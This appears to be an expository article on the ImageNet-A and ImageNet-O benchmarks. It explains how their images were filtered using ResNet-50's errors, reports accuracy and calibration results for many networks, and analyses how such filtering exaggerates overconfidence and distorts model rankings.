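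Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, compared many photographs from ImageNet and ImageNet-A and found that those in ImageNet-A have larger, more cluttered and more unusual backgrounds. For example, stingrays in ImageNet are mostly in water, but some in ImageNet-A lie on the shore.

To test whether the backgrounds mattered, they had ten volunteers draw boxes around the objects and cropped the photographs to those boxes. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 rose from 0% to 16.94% with the objects at roughly their original size, and to 25.17% when they were enlarged to fill the input. The network started at zero because of how the photographs were chosen, so almost any change would raise its accuracy. But when Li and colleagues fed in larger versions of the whole photographs, after some extra training at that size, accuracy reached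 only 3.91%. Background therefore seems to explain a good part of the difficulty.

### Can people recognise the objects?

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. The estimate is weak because they don't report how many people took the test, how many photographs those people saw or how they chose among the 200 classes.

These details matter. In an older test on ordinary ImageNet photographs, Russakovsky and colleagues tested two expert annotators, who first practised on a few hundred photographs and could give five guesses per photograph. One was wrong on 5.1% of 1,500 photographs and the other on 12.0% of 258. Two trained people differed by about seven percentage points on easier photographs, so a figure of 90% without a description of the test could easily be several points off.

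Li and colleagues ran a better documented test, though on a different set of images. They started from the cropped photographs, dropped those with very small objects, removed the ones that ResNet-50 could now recognise, and restored a normal amount of background, which left 3,286 images. They then trained four people on 600 ordinary photographs from the 200 classes and required them to reach 90% accuracy on another 200 photographs. Two failed, and the other two classified 600 of the new images, getting 79.5% and 76.7% right.

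These scores neither refute nor confirm the 90% estimate. The second round of filtering probably made the images harder, while removing distracting background probably made them easier, so it isn't clear how the same people would have done on ImageNet-A itself. Still, people did much better than the networks of the time. At least one of the two people recognised the object in 92% of the images, and each did far better than the best network in the comparison, which scored just under 50%.

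The selection also partly explains the high human accuracy. The graduate students knew which class they were looking for and kept only photographs in which they could recognise it. Li and colleagues' volunteers, who later cropped the photographs, still rejected 127 of the 7,500 (1.7%) because they showed objects from several categories or because the volunteers couldn't find the labelled object. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and another labelled "cucumber" showed eyeshades. Such errors are too rare to explain why networks fail on ImageNet-A, but they mean that even a perfect classifier would probably score slightly below 100%.

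### Building ImageNet-O

Before ImageNet-O, researchers showed ImageNet networks noise, blobs, textures or photographs of scenes from other datasets to test whether the networks could detect unknown objects. Some of these images differ from ImageNet photographs even in local pixel patterns. A detector could therefore flag them based on those patterns alone, without identifying the object as new.

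Hendrycks and colleagues wanted photographs that differed from ImageNet-1K only in what they showed. They started with ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection of about 22,000 classes, gathered in the same way. They deleted everything that belonged to ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes and ran a ResNet-50 on the rest. They kept the photographs that the network assigned to one of those 1,000 classes with high confidence, although they give no numerical threshold for "high". Finally, they selected 2,000 good photographs by hand.

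ImageNet-O has its own list of 200 familiar classes, which partly overlaps with ImageNet-A's list. The ordinary photographs for the comparison come from these classes.

ImageNet-O is a fair test only if the network has never learned the classes meant to be unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend training only on ImageNet-1K, since the test becomes trivial for a network trained on ImageNet-22K. Basart also warns that ImageNet-O overlaps with ImageNet-21K, which many researchers use for pretraining. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have seen some of the same photographs with their correct labels.

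### What the two filters selected for

The filter for ImageNet-A selected images by low confidence in the right class, and the one for ImageNet-O by high confidence in a wrong class. Suppose ResNet-50 assigns a photograph of a dragonfly 5% confidence for "dragonfly" and 12% for "manhole cover", with the rest spread thinly over other classes. The network is wrong but very unsure, and the photograph can still enter ImageNet-A. An unknown object whose leading class gets 12% would not enter ImageNet-O.

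Only ImageNet-O was selected for overconfidence, so ResNet-50's high confidence on its photographs is a direct result of the filter. ImageNet-A's filter guarantees that the models used for filtering misclassify its images, but not that they do so confidently.

The 15% limit does indirectly favour confident mistakes, though. If a wrong class gets 85% or more, the right class can't get more than 15%, so the photograph always passes. If the wrong class gets 45% and the right class 40%, the photograph is deleted. The filter therefore removes errors in which the right class was a close second, and the network's confidence in such errors is often moderate.

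Hendrycks and colleagues write that they selected "low-confidence images", and their detailed account makes clear that they mean low confidence in the correct class. Descriptions of ImageNet-A sometimes miss this distinction. Li and colleagues, for example, write that its creators deleted photographs that ResNet-50 "misclassified with low confidence", which would mean that they selected directly for overconfidence.

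### Scoring with 200 of the 1,000 logits

Because ImageNet-A covers only 200 classes, the scoring rule drops the other 800 logits and applies softmax to those that remain. If *S* is the set of 200 classes and *p*ᵢ is the original probability of class *i*, the new probability is

$$p_i^{(S)} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{z_j}} = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in S}p_j}$$

The denominator on the right is the total probability that the network originally gave to the 200 classes. This total is always below one, so dividing by it raises the probability of each of those classes.

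The effect can be large. If one class has a logit of 5 and all the others have 0, its probability is 13% among 1,000 classes and 43% among 200. With a logit of 8, the probability rises from 75% to 94%. The logits are the same in both cases, so the added confidence reflects no new information about the photograph. The lowest possible confidence also rises, from 0.1% to 0.5%.

Confidence can fall only if the network's top class is one of the 800 that the rule drops. Suppose a network assigns 90% to a dropped class and 5% to the 200 remaining classes combined, including 2% to the most probable of them. That most probable remaining class becomes the new answer, with a confidence of 2 / 5, or 40%.

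Ignoring a network's scores for the other 800 classes can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, but never the reverse. If the correct class scores highest among all 1,000, it also scores highest among the 200, whereas a wrong class that scores highest may be one of those dropped. Accuracy is therefore at least as high as with all 1,000 classes. Ordinary networks usually get at least 90% on normal photographs from the 200 classes. That figure is the right baseline for their ImageNet-A scores, rather than their lower accuracy on all of ImageNet-1K.

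The rule also affected the filtering. Suppose the unchanged ResNet-50, choosing among 1,000 classes, gave "dragonfly" a probability of 4% and the 200 classes a combined 25%. Renormalising over those 200 raises "dragonfly" to 16%, which is over the limit, so the photograph is deleted.

For ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues likewise take confidence from a model that classifies the 200 familiar classes. They do this for both the ordinary and the unknown-class photographs, but restricting the classes doesn't raise every confidence score by the same amount, so it can change how the photographs rank by confidence. Scores from a 200-class test are not directly comparable with scores from a test that uses all 1,000 classes.

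### Changes between the 2019 and 2021 versions

The first version of *Natural Adversarial Examples*, from July 2019, presented only ImageNet-A. A later revision added ImageNet-O. The description of the image sources also changed, and the 2021 version lists iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo.

The purpose also changed. The early text presents the photographs as "natural adversarial examples", a realistic counterpart to images with small computed changes. The abstract of the version that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021 instead emphasises filtering as a way to create datasets "with limited spurious cues", such as a background that reveals the answer. This description is only partly right. The filter removes every photograph that ResNet-50 classifies correctly, whether the network relied on the background or recognised the object. Misleading cues can also remain, because they are one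 reason a network misclassifies a photograph.

The 2021 version also appears to contain a mistake about the classes. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, prints two different lists of the 200 ImageNet-A classes. The first includes "snow leopard", which the main paper gives as an example of an excluded class, and lacks "manhole cover", the wrong prediction in the paper's dragonfly example. The second list has neither problem and matches the 2019 list.

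## How did the first models do on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O?

Between 2019 and 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues tested 27 networks and variants on the two sets. On ImageNet-A, 21 of the 27 scored below 10%, although ordinary classifiers usually score above 90% on normal photographs from the same 200 classes. The table gives four of the results.

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O AUPR |
|---|---|---|
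| ResNet-50 | 2.17% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| Random guessing | 0.5% | 16.67% |

Res2Net is a ResNet whose blocks process features at several scales. DeiT is a transformer that cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate to each other.

ResNet-50 got 2.17% of ImageNet-A's photographs right, DenseNet-121 got 2.16%, and the much older AlexNet got 1.77%. The ResNet-50 score most likely belongs to a network with the same design as the publicly released ResNet-50 but different weights. A model used to filter the photographs can't get any of them right, and the released version did score exactly 0% in the experiments in *On Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation* (2020).

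### Size and design

Accuracy rose steadily with network size, from 1.15% for an 18-layer ResNet to 6.05% for a 152-layer one. Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation blocks to ResNet-50 raised its accuracy from 2.17% to 6.17%, slightly above the plain ResNet-152. These blocks average each feature over the whole picture, then use the averages to strengthen some features and weaken others.

Adding the same blocks to ResNeXt-101, a relative of the ResNet, raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on normal photographs and by about ten points on ImageNet-A. Two networks can therefore score almost the same on the standard test and still differ a lot on ImageNet-A.

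DeiT-base had the best score, 28.2%, but it's unclear how much of that is due to its transformer design. DeiT's usual training recipe also blends photographs together, along with their labels, and this alone raises ImageNet-A accuracy.

### Changes to training

The next table compares ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Cutout blanks out a square of each training photograph, and AugMix blends several distorted versions of the same photograph. CutMix pastes a patch of one photograph into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each photograph covers.

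| Training | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | 1.68% |
| AugMix | 3.8% |
| Cutout | 4.4% |
| Mixup | 6.6% |
| CutMix | 7.3% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |

The smaller gains may not come from the methods. *On Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation* reports that a ResNet-50 trained for 300 passes through the data without any of these methods scored 4.2%. Compared with that model, AugMix and Cutout added nothing, while Mixup and CutMix still added two or three points.

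Adversarial training did no better in a separate experiment. In an earlier revision of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 from scratch on the 200 classes, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 1.31%. Adding random noise to the training photographs raised this to 2.13%. Replacing the noise with changes computed to fool the network raised it to 2.28% with a one-step calculation and 2.69% with a ten-step one. Plain noise thus produced more than half of the total gain. The ten-step version also lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 89.22% to 81.88%, too large a loss for about a hundred more correct answers out of 7,500.

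Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more than any of the augmentation methods, but the network still got almost nine photographs in ten wrong.

The researchers also tried the most direct remedy, fine-tuning a network on 80% of ImageNet-A and testing it on the rest, but saw no clear gain. If the photographs fooled networks in only a few simple ways, about 6,000 examples should have been enough to learn them. Part of the reason may be that the researchers included at most 15 photographs per confusion, which kept the mistakes varied and left few examples of each.

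### A billion Instagram images

Much more data made a much larger difference. Facebook had trained four ResNeXt-101 networks on about a billion Instagram images, with hashtags as labels, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared them with a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, which scored 10.2% on ImageNet-A. A network of identical design scored 45.4% after the Instagram training, and the largest of the four reached 61.0%.

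These are Orhan's corrected figures. An earlier version of the paper reported 2.3% for the ImageNet network and 16.6% for the best Instagram network, so its abstract described accuracy on ImageNet-A as low. The later figures are the ones to use because the 10.2% matches what Hendrycks and colleagues found for the same design.

Orhan estimates that the largest network's accuracy is about 25 points lower on ImageNet-A than on normal photographs. This is probably an underestimate, because it uses accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes (85.4%) as the baseline. With the baseline of 90% or more for the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, the gap is at least about 30 points.

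A strong attack that made small computed changes to images reduced the Instagram networks' accuracy to between 0.0% and 0.3%, similar to the ImageNet network's. Evidently, a network can do well on unaltered photographs that fool other networks without being able to resist computed changes.

### What the mistakes looked like

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described the kinds of mistakes they saw. A network classified a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face. It mistook a black and white dragonfly for a skunk, apparently because of the colours.

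Other errors seemed to come from things that often appear with a class. Networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. They also applied some categories too broadly, labeling shadows as sundials and digital clocks as keyboards or calculators. Their answers could also change erratically between similar pictures. For example, a swimming alligator was labeled a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames.

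The researchers chose these examples from photographs that had already fooled a network, and they don't report how often each kind of mistake occurs. The causes they suggest are also mostly interpretation. When a network labels a black and white dragonfly a skunk, a person will naturally think of colour, but the network may have responded to something else.

Changing the suspected cause of an error gives better evidence. In their supplement, Hendrycks and colleagues show a picture that a network classified as "banana" with high confidence. The network got it right when they changed the picture's colours, which makes a good case that colour caused the error in that one picture. Li and colleagues tested backgrounds more broadly with a cropping experiment, which suggested that backgrounds explain a good part of the difficulty.

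The evidence that models fail because they rely on texture is weaker than the examples might suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 on pictures redrawn with the textures of artworks, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 1.31% to 2.09%, and accuracy on normal photographs dropped to 65.87%.

Orhan tested reliance on texture with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The ImageNet network classified them by shape 25.9% of the time, the largest Instagram network 42.8%, and people 95.9%. The Instagram network got 61% of ImageNet-A right even though it still relied mostly on texture. Reliance on texture may cause some of the errors, but a network can avoid most of them while still relying on texture.

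### Near chance on ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O tests whether a model gives unknown objects lower confidence than ordinary photographs. ResNet-50 did not, and its AUPR of 16.2% was just below the 16.67% expected from guessing. Its confidence was therefore useless for detecting unknown objects, and even slightly misleading.

It could have been worse. If every one of the 2,000 unknown objects had received higher confidence than all 10,000 ordinary photographs, AUPR would have been

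$$1 - \frac{10{,}000}{2{,}000}\,\ln\frac{12{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 8.8\%$$

ResNet-50's score is much closer to guessing than to this complete reversal. It is poor partly because ResNet-50 was used to select the images, but several networks that were not used in the selection also scored below chance, including AlexNet (15.4%), an 18-layer ResNet (15.2%) and DenseNet-121 (16.1%).

Changes that improved accuracy on ImageNet-A helped less on ImageNet-O. Squeeze-and-Excitation blocks nearly tripled ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A but raised its AUPR on ImageNet-O only from 16.2% to 17.5%. Even DeiT-base, the best of the 27 models on both sets, had an AUPR of only 24.8%.

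Hendrycks and colleagues also tried three other ways to detect unknown objects, in case softmax confidence was simply the wrong signal:

- **A separate confidence output.** They trained a ResNet with an extra branch whose only job was to estimate how sure the network should be. AUPR was 14.3%, about two points lower than with softmax confidence.
- **The largest logit.** This skips softmax and uses the raw score of the top class. AUPR fell from 16.1% to 15.8% for DenseNet-121 and rose from 20.5% to 20.6% for a ResNeXt-101. Over more than ten networks the method was slightly worse.
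- **Predicting rotations.** A ResNet-50 also learned to tell how far a picture had been turned, a task that had helped with unknown objects elsewhere. AUPR stayed at 16.2%.

The tests left out Outlier Exposure, which trains a network on examples of unfamiliar images, because its inventors had not got it to work on ImageNet-1K at full image size. The results therefore don't rule out that training on unknown objects would help. But they make it unlikely that the early networks' logits contained a good signal of unfamiliar images that softmax obscured.

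### How confident were the wrong answers?

The main result for ImageNet-A was accuracy, but accuracy alone can't show overconfidence. Hendrycks and colleagues also measured calibration, but they reported it only in the supplement, in bar charts without printed values. The charts compare smaller with larger networks, and networks with and without Squeeze-and-Excitation blocks. Judging from the axes, RMS calibration error was roughly between 30% and 65%, and AURRA was below 20%.

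The exact scores below come from two other papers. The first three rows are from *On Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation* and the last three are from Orhan. The last column is the AURRA that a network of the same accuracy would get if it ranked every right answer above every wrong one, which is *a*(1 − ln *a*) for accuracy *a*.

| Network | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | AURRA | AURRA with perfect ranking |
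|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, public release | 0% | 62.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, 300 passes | 4.2% | 54.0% | 3.9% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 7.3% | 45.0% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 10.2% | 54.5% | 12.3% | 33.5% |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 45.4% | 26.8% | 66.3% | 81.3% |
| Largest Instagram network | 61.0% | 17.6% | 82.4% | 91.2% |

The public ResNet-50 got every ImageNet-A image wrong, so the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy equals its average confidence. *On Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation* reports that gap as 55.8%. This is serious overconfidence, roughly ten times the calibration error that Guo and colleagues found for a ResNet-152 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it is far below the 99.94% in the candle example. Confidence varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 28 points (the square root of 62.6² − 55.8²),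 so the famous examples come from the top of a broad range. Scoring with only 200 classes probably also raised the average.

CutMix lowered confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 46.8 points for the ResNet-50 trained for 300 passes and 36.5 points for the one trained with CutMix. If both networks were overconfident at nearly every confidence level, adding each one's accuracy to its gap gives an average confidence of about 51% and 44%.

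However, the lower confidence was no better at indicating which answers were right. When confidence is unrelated to correctness, AURRA equals accuracy, and for the CutMix network the two were 7.2% and 7.3%. They differed by at most 0.6 points for all ten ResNet-50 variants in that comparison. A system that passed its least confident cases to a person would have done about as well on these photographs by passing on cases at random.

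Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better calibration either. The ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet got more photographs right than the CutMix network, but its calibration error was almost ten points higher.

The Instagram networks improved on every measure. Their ranking became useful, and the largest covered about 70% of the distance between uninformative and perfect, compared with 9% for the ImageNet-only ResNeXt-101. It is less clear whether they also became less confident. For the two networks of the same design, calibration error fell by 27.7 points while accuracy rose by 35.2, so more correct answers could account for the whole improvement in calibration, even if confidence stayed as high as before.

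## Does choosing images that fool a model exaggerate overconfidence?

Even a perfectly calibrated network would look severely overconfident on a test made up of its own mistakes. The public ResNet-50 got every photograph in ImageNet-A wrong, with an average confidence of about 56%, but this doesn't by itself show that it is severely overconfident. For a network that wasn't used to filter the images, the result depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the filter model.

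### Filtering a calibrated network's mistakes

Suppose a network classifies 10,000 photographs, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 500 wrong in the first half and 2,000 wrong in the second, so it is right 90% of the time at 0.9 and 60% of the time at 0.6. The network is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and its accuracy and mean confidence are both 75%.

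Now a researcher builds a test set from the 2,500 errors. The network's accuracy on this set is zero, and its mean confidence is

$$\frac{500 \times 0.9 + 2{,}000 \times 0.6}{2{,}500} = 0.66$$

The ECE is also 0.66. The network's confidence on each remaining photograph is unchanged, and its mean confidence has dropped from 0.75 to 0.66. All of the calibration error comes from leaving out the 7,500 photographs that the network got right.

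A better network can look worse on a test made from its own errors. Suppose a calibrated network has a confidence of 0.99 on half of 10,000 photographs and 0.9 on the other half. It makes only 550 errors, but its mean confidence on them is 0.91. Its accuracy on a test made from those errors is zero, so its ECE on that test is also 0.91.

The public ResNet-50's 56% is lower than either of these numbers, so by itself it isn't evidence that the network is overconfident on ordinary photographs. Guo and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 5% for a ResNet-152 on unselected ImageNet photographs. That figure is much better evidence of such overconfidence, and it is far smaller.

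### Testing a network that took no part

A new network classifies the same 10,000 photographs. For simplicity, it gives each one the same confidence as the filter model did, and it is perfectly calibrated. Within each half, its errors are independent of the filter model's, so it is just as likely to fail on photographs the filter model got right as on those it got wrong.

On the filtered set, the new network correctly classifies 90% of the 500 photographs at confidence 0.9 and 60% of the 2,000 at confidence 0.6. That makes 450 + 1,200 = 1,650 right answers, or 66%. Its mean confidence is also 0.66, so it is still calibrated. Its accuracy and mean confidence have both fallen from the original 75% because most of the filter model's errors were on low-confidence photographs.

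Selection therefore makes the new network look overconfident only if it tends to fail on the same photographs as the filter model. The rows of the table differ in how much the two models' failures overlap, but in every row the new network is 75% accurate and perfectly calibrated on the full 10,000 photographs.

| Relation between the two networks' errors | Accuracy on the filtered set | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
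|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0% | 66% | 66 points |
| Correlation of 0.5 within each half | 33% | 66% | 33 points |
| Independent within each half | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| No errors in common | 100% | 66% | −34 points |

The result can be stated more generally. Take the photographs on which the new network has confidence *p*. Let *a* be its accuracy on all of them, and let *e* be its error rate on the ones that the filter model got wrong. Its overconfidence on the filtered set at that confidence is

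$$p - (1 - e) = (p - a) + \bigl[e - (1 - a)\bigr]$$

The term *p* − *a* is the network's overconfidence before filtering. The term in square brackets is how much higher its error rate is on photographs that fooled the filter model. If the network was calibrated before filtering, *p* − *a* is zero, and the overconfidence on the filtered set measures only how much the two networks' errors overlap.

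The argument doesn't require the two networks to have the same confidences, but it does assume that the filter model's mistakes alone decide which photographs stay, and that the new network was calibrated on the unfiltered collection. Neither assumption quite holds for ImageNet-A. Its filter also required the model to fail on ten crops and have low confidence in the right class, and people then made the final selection. The researchers gathered the candidate photographs separately from the training data, taking most of the animal photographs from iNaturalist, so networks may have been overconfident on them before any filtering.

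Shared errors can also come from wrong labels, not only from a weakness common to both networks. If a photograph is mislabeled, every good network will be marked wrong for identifying it correctly.

### How far ImageNet-A errors are shared

Although DenseNet-121 has a different design from ResNet-50, the model used to filter the images, it scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, the same as a freshly trained ResNet-50. It should have got a large share of the images right if its errors had been independent of ResNet-50's.

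Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to make the errors less alike by changing the training data. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scenes, because earlier research had found that networks trained on it learn different features. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the network classified only 1.56% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly. DeiT-base, a transformer, did much better but still misclassified 72% of them.

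Models don't always share mistakes to this degree. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that questions that fooled the language model BERT in one filtered dataset did not reliably fool the weaker model GPT-1.

It is harder to say how much of the measured overconfidence comes from shared errors. For the ResNet-50 trained for 300 passes, average confidence was about 47 percentage points above accuracy. To separate the effect of shared errors from overconfidence that was already there before filtering, we would need the network's calibration on the unfiltered downloaded photographs, but the ImageNet-A paper reports calibration only for the final set.

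The argument also applies to ImageNet-O, which includes only images that ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. AlexNet and DenseNet-121 did slightly worse than chance at detecting these unknown objects. If their confidence were unrelated to ResNet-50's, the selection would not have affected them, and they should have detected these objects as well as they detect unselected ones. Evidently, they share some of ResNet-50's overconfidence on these images.

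### How the filter model distorts comparisons

A filtered set magnifies differences between networks. Suppose the filter model misclassifies 10,000 of 100,000 photographs, which become the filtered set, and a better network corrects 2,000 of those errors without making new ones. The better network's accuracy is 2 points higher on the whole collection (92% instead of 90%) but 20 points higher on the filtered set (20% instead of 0%).

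Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet networks in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. On several new test sets made without a filter model, a network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicted its accuracy on the new photographs well, with the points close to a straight line on suitably scaled axes. On ImageNet-A, the line bent sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored near chance, while scores rose steeply among more accurate networks. Taori and colleagues attribute the bend to the filtering.

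The filter model is also ranked incorrectly. The table shows results from *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). ObjectNet, which was built without a filter model, is a test set of objects photographed with controlled backgrounds and viewpoints.

| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 14.2% | 1.75% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 27.6% | 1.37% |
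| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 28.3% | 2.69% |
| ResNet-50, public release | 75.8% | 36.2% | 0.21% |
| ViT-B/32, a transformer | 75.8% | 30.9% | 9.64% |

ResNet-50 beats AlexNet by about 20 points on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but it comes last on ImageNet-A. It matches ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and beats it by five points on ObjectNet, but ViT-B/32 gets about 46 times as many ImageNet-A photographs right. The ImageNet-A results alone would give a very misleading idea of these networks.

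### Changing the filter model

ImageNet-A was filtered only with ResNet-50s, so it can't show how a different filter model would have changed the results. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of changing the filter model, using 18 pretrained language models and four sets of questions. In two of the sets, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

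The researchers used each of the 18 models in turn as the filter. They partly trained the model on the task, then trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the training questions. They removed the test questions that these classifiers could answer reliably. This produced 18 versions of each test, which differed only in the filter model. Separately, they trained all 18 models on the ordinary training data and scored each one on every version.

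Stronger filter models generally produced tests that were harder for all models. On one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The rankings also depended on the filter model, even excluding cases where a model was tested on questions it had filtered. Phang and colleagues say some of this instability may be noise, because a few questions can change the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. On the multiple-choice tests, where most scores stayed far above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, although their exact order varied.

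When the filter and the tested model started from the same pretrained model, the tested model fell several places in the ranking in almost every case and never rose, which noise doesn't explain. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. The filter and the tested model were trained separately on the task, so they had only their pretrained starting point in common, but that was enough to give them many of the same errors.

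Filtering also left a higher proportion of questions with disputed answers. Five people had labelled each question in the sentence tests, and they agreed less on the questions that remained after stronger filtering. Some of these questions may be difficult, and others may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

Phang and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. Their filter was also milder than ImageNet-A's because it removed easy questions rather than keeping only outright mistakes. Still, the penalty for related models is what the derivation predicts when models share errors, and a calibrated model whose accuracy dropped for this reason would also look overconfident.

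### Should anyone build tests this way?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. Their main objection is that such a test rewards researchers for building models that are "different without being better". A model can get a high score by making fewer errors than the model used to select the examples, but it can also do so just by making different errors, because the test leaves out the questions that would expose them.

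In the last row of the table of overlapping errors, an extreme case, the new network makes 2,500 errors in 10,000, as many as the filter model, but scores 100% on the filtered set. Bowman and Dahl suggest that someone could aim for this result by pretraining a model only on data that the filter model had never seen.

They also object that filtering can remove whole skills from a test. If the filter model has already mastered a skill, few questions that need it will remain, so a new model that lacks the skill may lose almost no points. They add in a footnote that one could build an unreasonable test for any imperfect model by including only questions it gets wrong.

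The usual defence of adversarial tests is that ordinary tests have become too easy. Bowman and Dahl agree, but would rather make ordinary tests harder, larger and better labelled. A few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 language examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, while filtering supplies difficult examples for much less.

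Phang and colleagues, who include Bowman, reach a milder conclusion a few months later. They consider adversarial tests viable if researchers evaluate many different models and don't use the filter models to judge how hard the test is. Combining several filter models might also spread the penalty more fairly, although it would require more resources and still favour questions with disputed labels.

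The objections are strong against using ImageNet-A to rank networks, but they matter much less if the purpose is to show that a kind of error exists. If DenseNet-121 misclassifies a clear photograph of a dragonfly, that is an error regardless of how the researchers found the photograph.

### Backgrounds and small objects

Errors that several networks share must come from the photographs or from what the networks learned. The cropping experiment by Li and colleagues suggested that backgrounds and object size contribute. Its results for networks that weren't used to select the images are more informative than those for ResNet-50, whose score had to start at zero because the images were chosen to fool it.

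| Network | Whole photographs | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with adversarial training | 44.7% | 59.6% |

Cropping helped every network by 11 to 29 points. But even the best one failed on 40% of the cropped photographs, so distracting backgrounds and small objects are only part of the problem.

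Li and colleagues also separated the photographs by object size. In 868 of them, the object spanned at most an eighth of the picture in either direction. ResNet-50 recognised 7.6% of these objects when the crop kept them at about their original size, and 27.5% at double that size. In 2,140 other photographs, the object spanned more than half the picture, and doubling its size raised accuracy only from 11.9% to 13.8%. Something other than size, such as an unusual pose or partial concealment, makes most of those large objects hard to recognise.

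To see what the networks responded to, Li and colleagues computed heatmaps for 100 random ImageNet-A photographs. These heatmaps estimate which regions contributed most to an answer. For about 70% of a ResNeXt-50's errors, the highlighted region did not overlap the object. The network's confidence in these errors varied, so a misleading background can cause a wrong answer without making the network very confident in it. The network labelled a stingray "volcano" with 88% confidence, but it gave "stone wall" only 32% for a garter snake lying beside stones.

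### Zooming in on the centre

Taesiri and colleagues found a simpler way to raise ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%. They enlarged each photograph and kept only the centre, without anyone marking where the object was.

The useful parts of ImageNet-A photographs are usually near the middle. Taesiri and colleagues divided each photograph into a grid of nine positions, tried many magnifications at each, and counted a position as a success if the network gave the right answer at any magnification. ResNet-50's success rate was about 25 percentage points lower at the worst position than at the centre. On most of the other test sets, the difference was between 1 and 5 points. A network could therefore score higher on ImageNet-A partly by giving more weight to the centre, without getting better at recognising unusual objects. An automatic object detector also found more objects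 on average in ImageNet-A photographs than in ordinary ImageNet photographs.

ResNet-50 classified 66.7% of ImageNet-A images correctly in at least one of 324 combinations of position and magnification. Guessing a different class each time would succeed on every image within 324 attempts, because there are only 200 classes. The comparison is more meaningful with 36 chosen combinations, where ResNet-50 reached 55.7%, against 18% for guessing. Even 55.7% is an upper limit, because the researchers used the correct labels to choose the 36 combinations, and picking the successful crop for each image also requires knowing the right answer.

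A practical system can't use the correct answer to choose a crop, so Taesiri and colleagues also tested a rule that takes the most confident prediction from all the zoomed-in crops. It raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32, which wasn't used to filter the images, from 9.6% to 24.7% on ImageNet-A. The same rule lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Framing explains part of the difficulty of ImageNet-A, but most of the errors remained.

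Accuracy also depends on training. A ResNet-50 with newer publicly released weights scored 16.6% on whole ImageNet-A photographs, compared with 0.2% for the older weights. Both networks have the same architecture, so many of the older one's errors came from how it was trained.

### Wrong and multiple labels

Some apparent errors come from faults in the test. Li and colleagues' volunteers, for example, rejected 127 photographs, including one of a pug with a basketball. A network that confidently answers "basketball" may be counted as confidently wrong even though the photograph does show one.

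Even if a network's answers to all 127 faulty photographs were really correct, its average overconfidence would fall by only 1.7 percentage points. The photographs matter more for stronger models. A model with 90% accuracy makes 750 errors on ImageNet-A, and up to 17% of those could come from these photographs.

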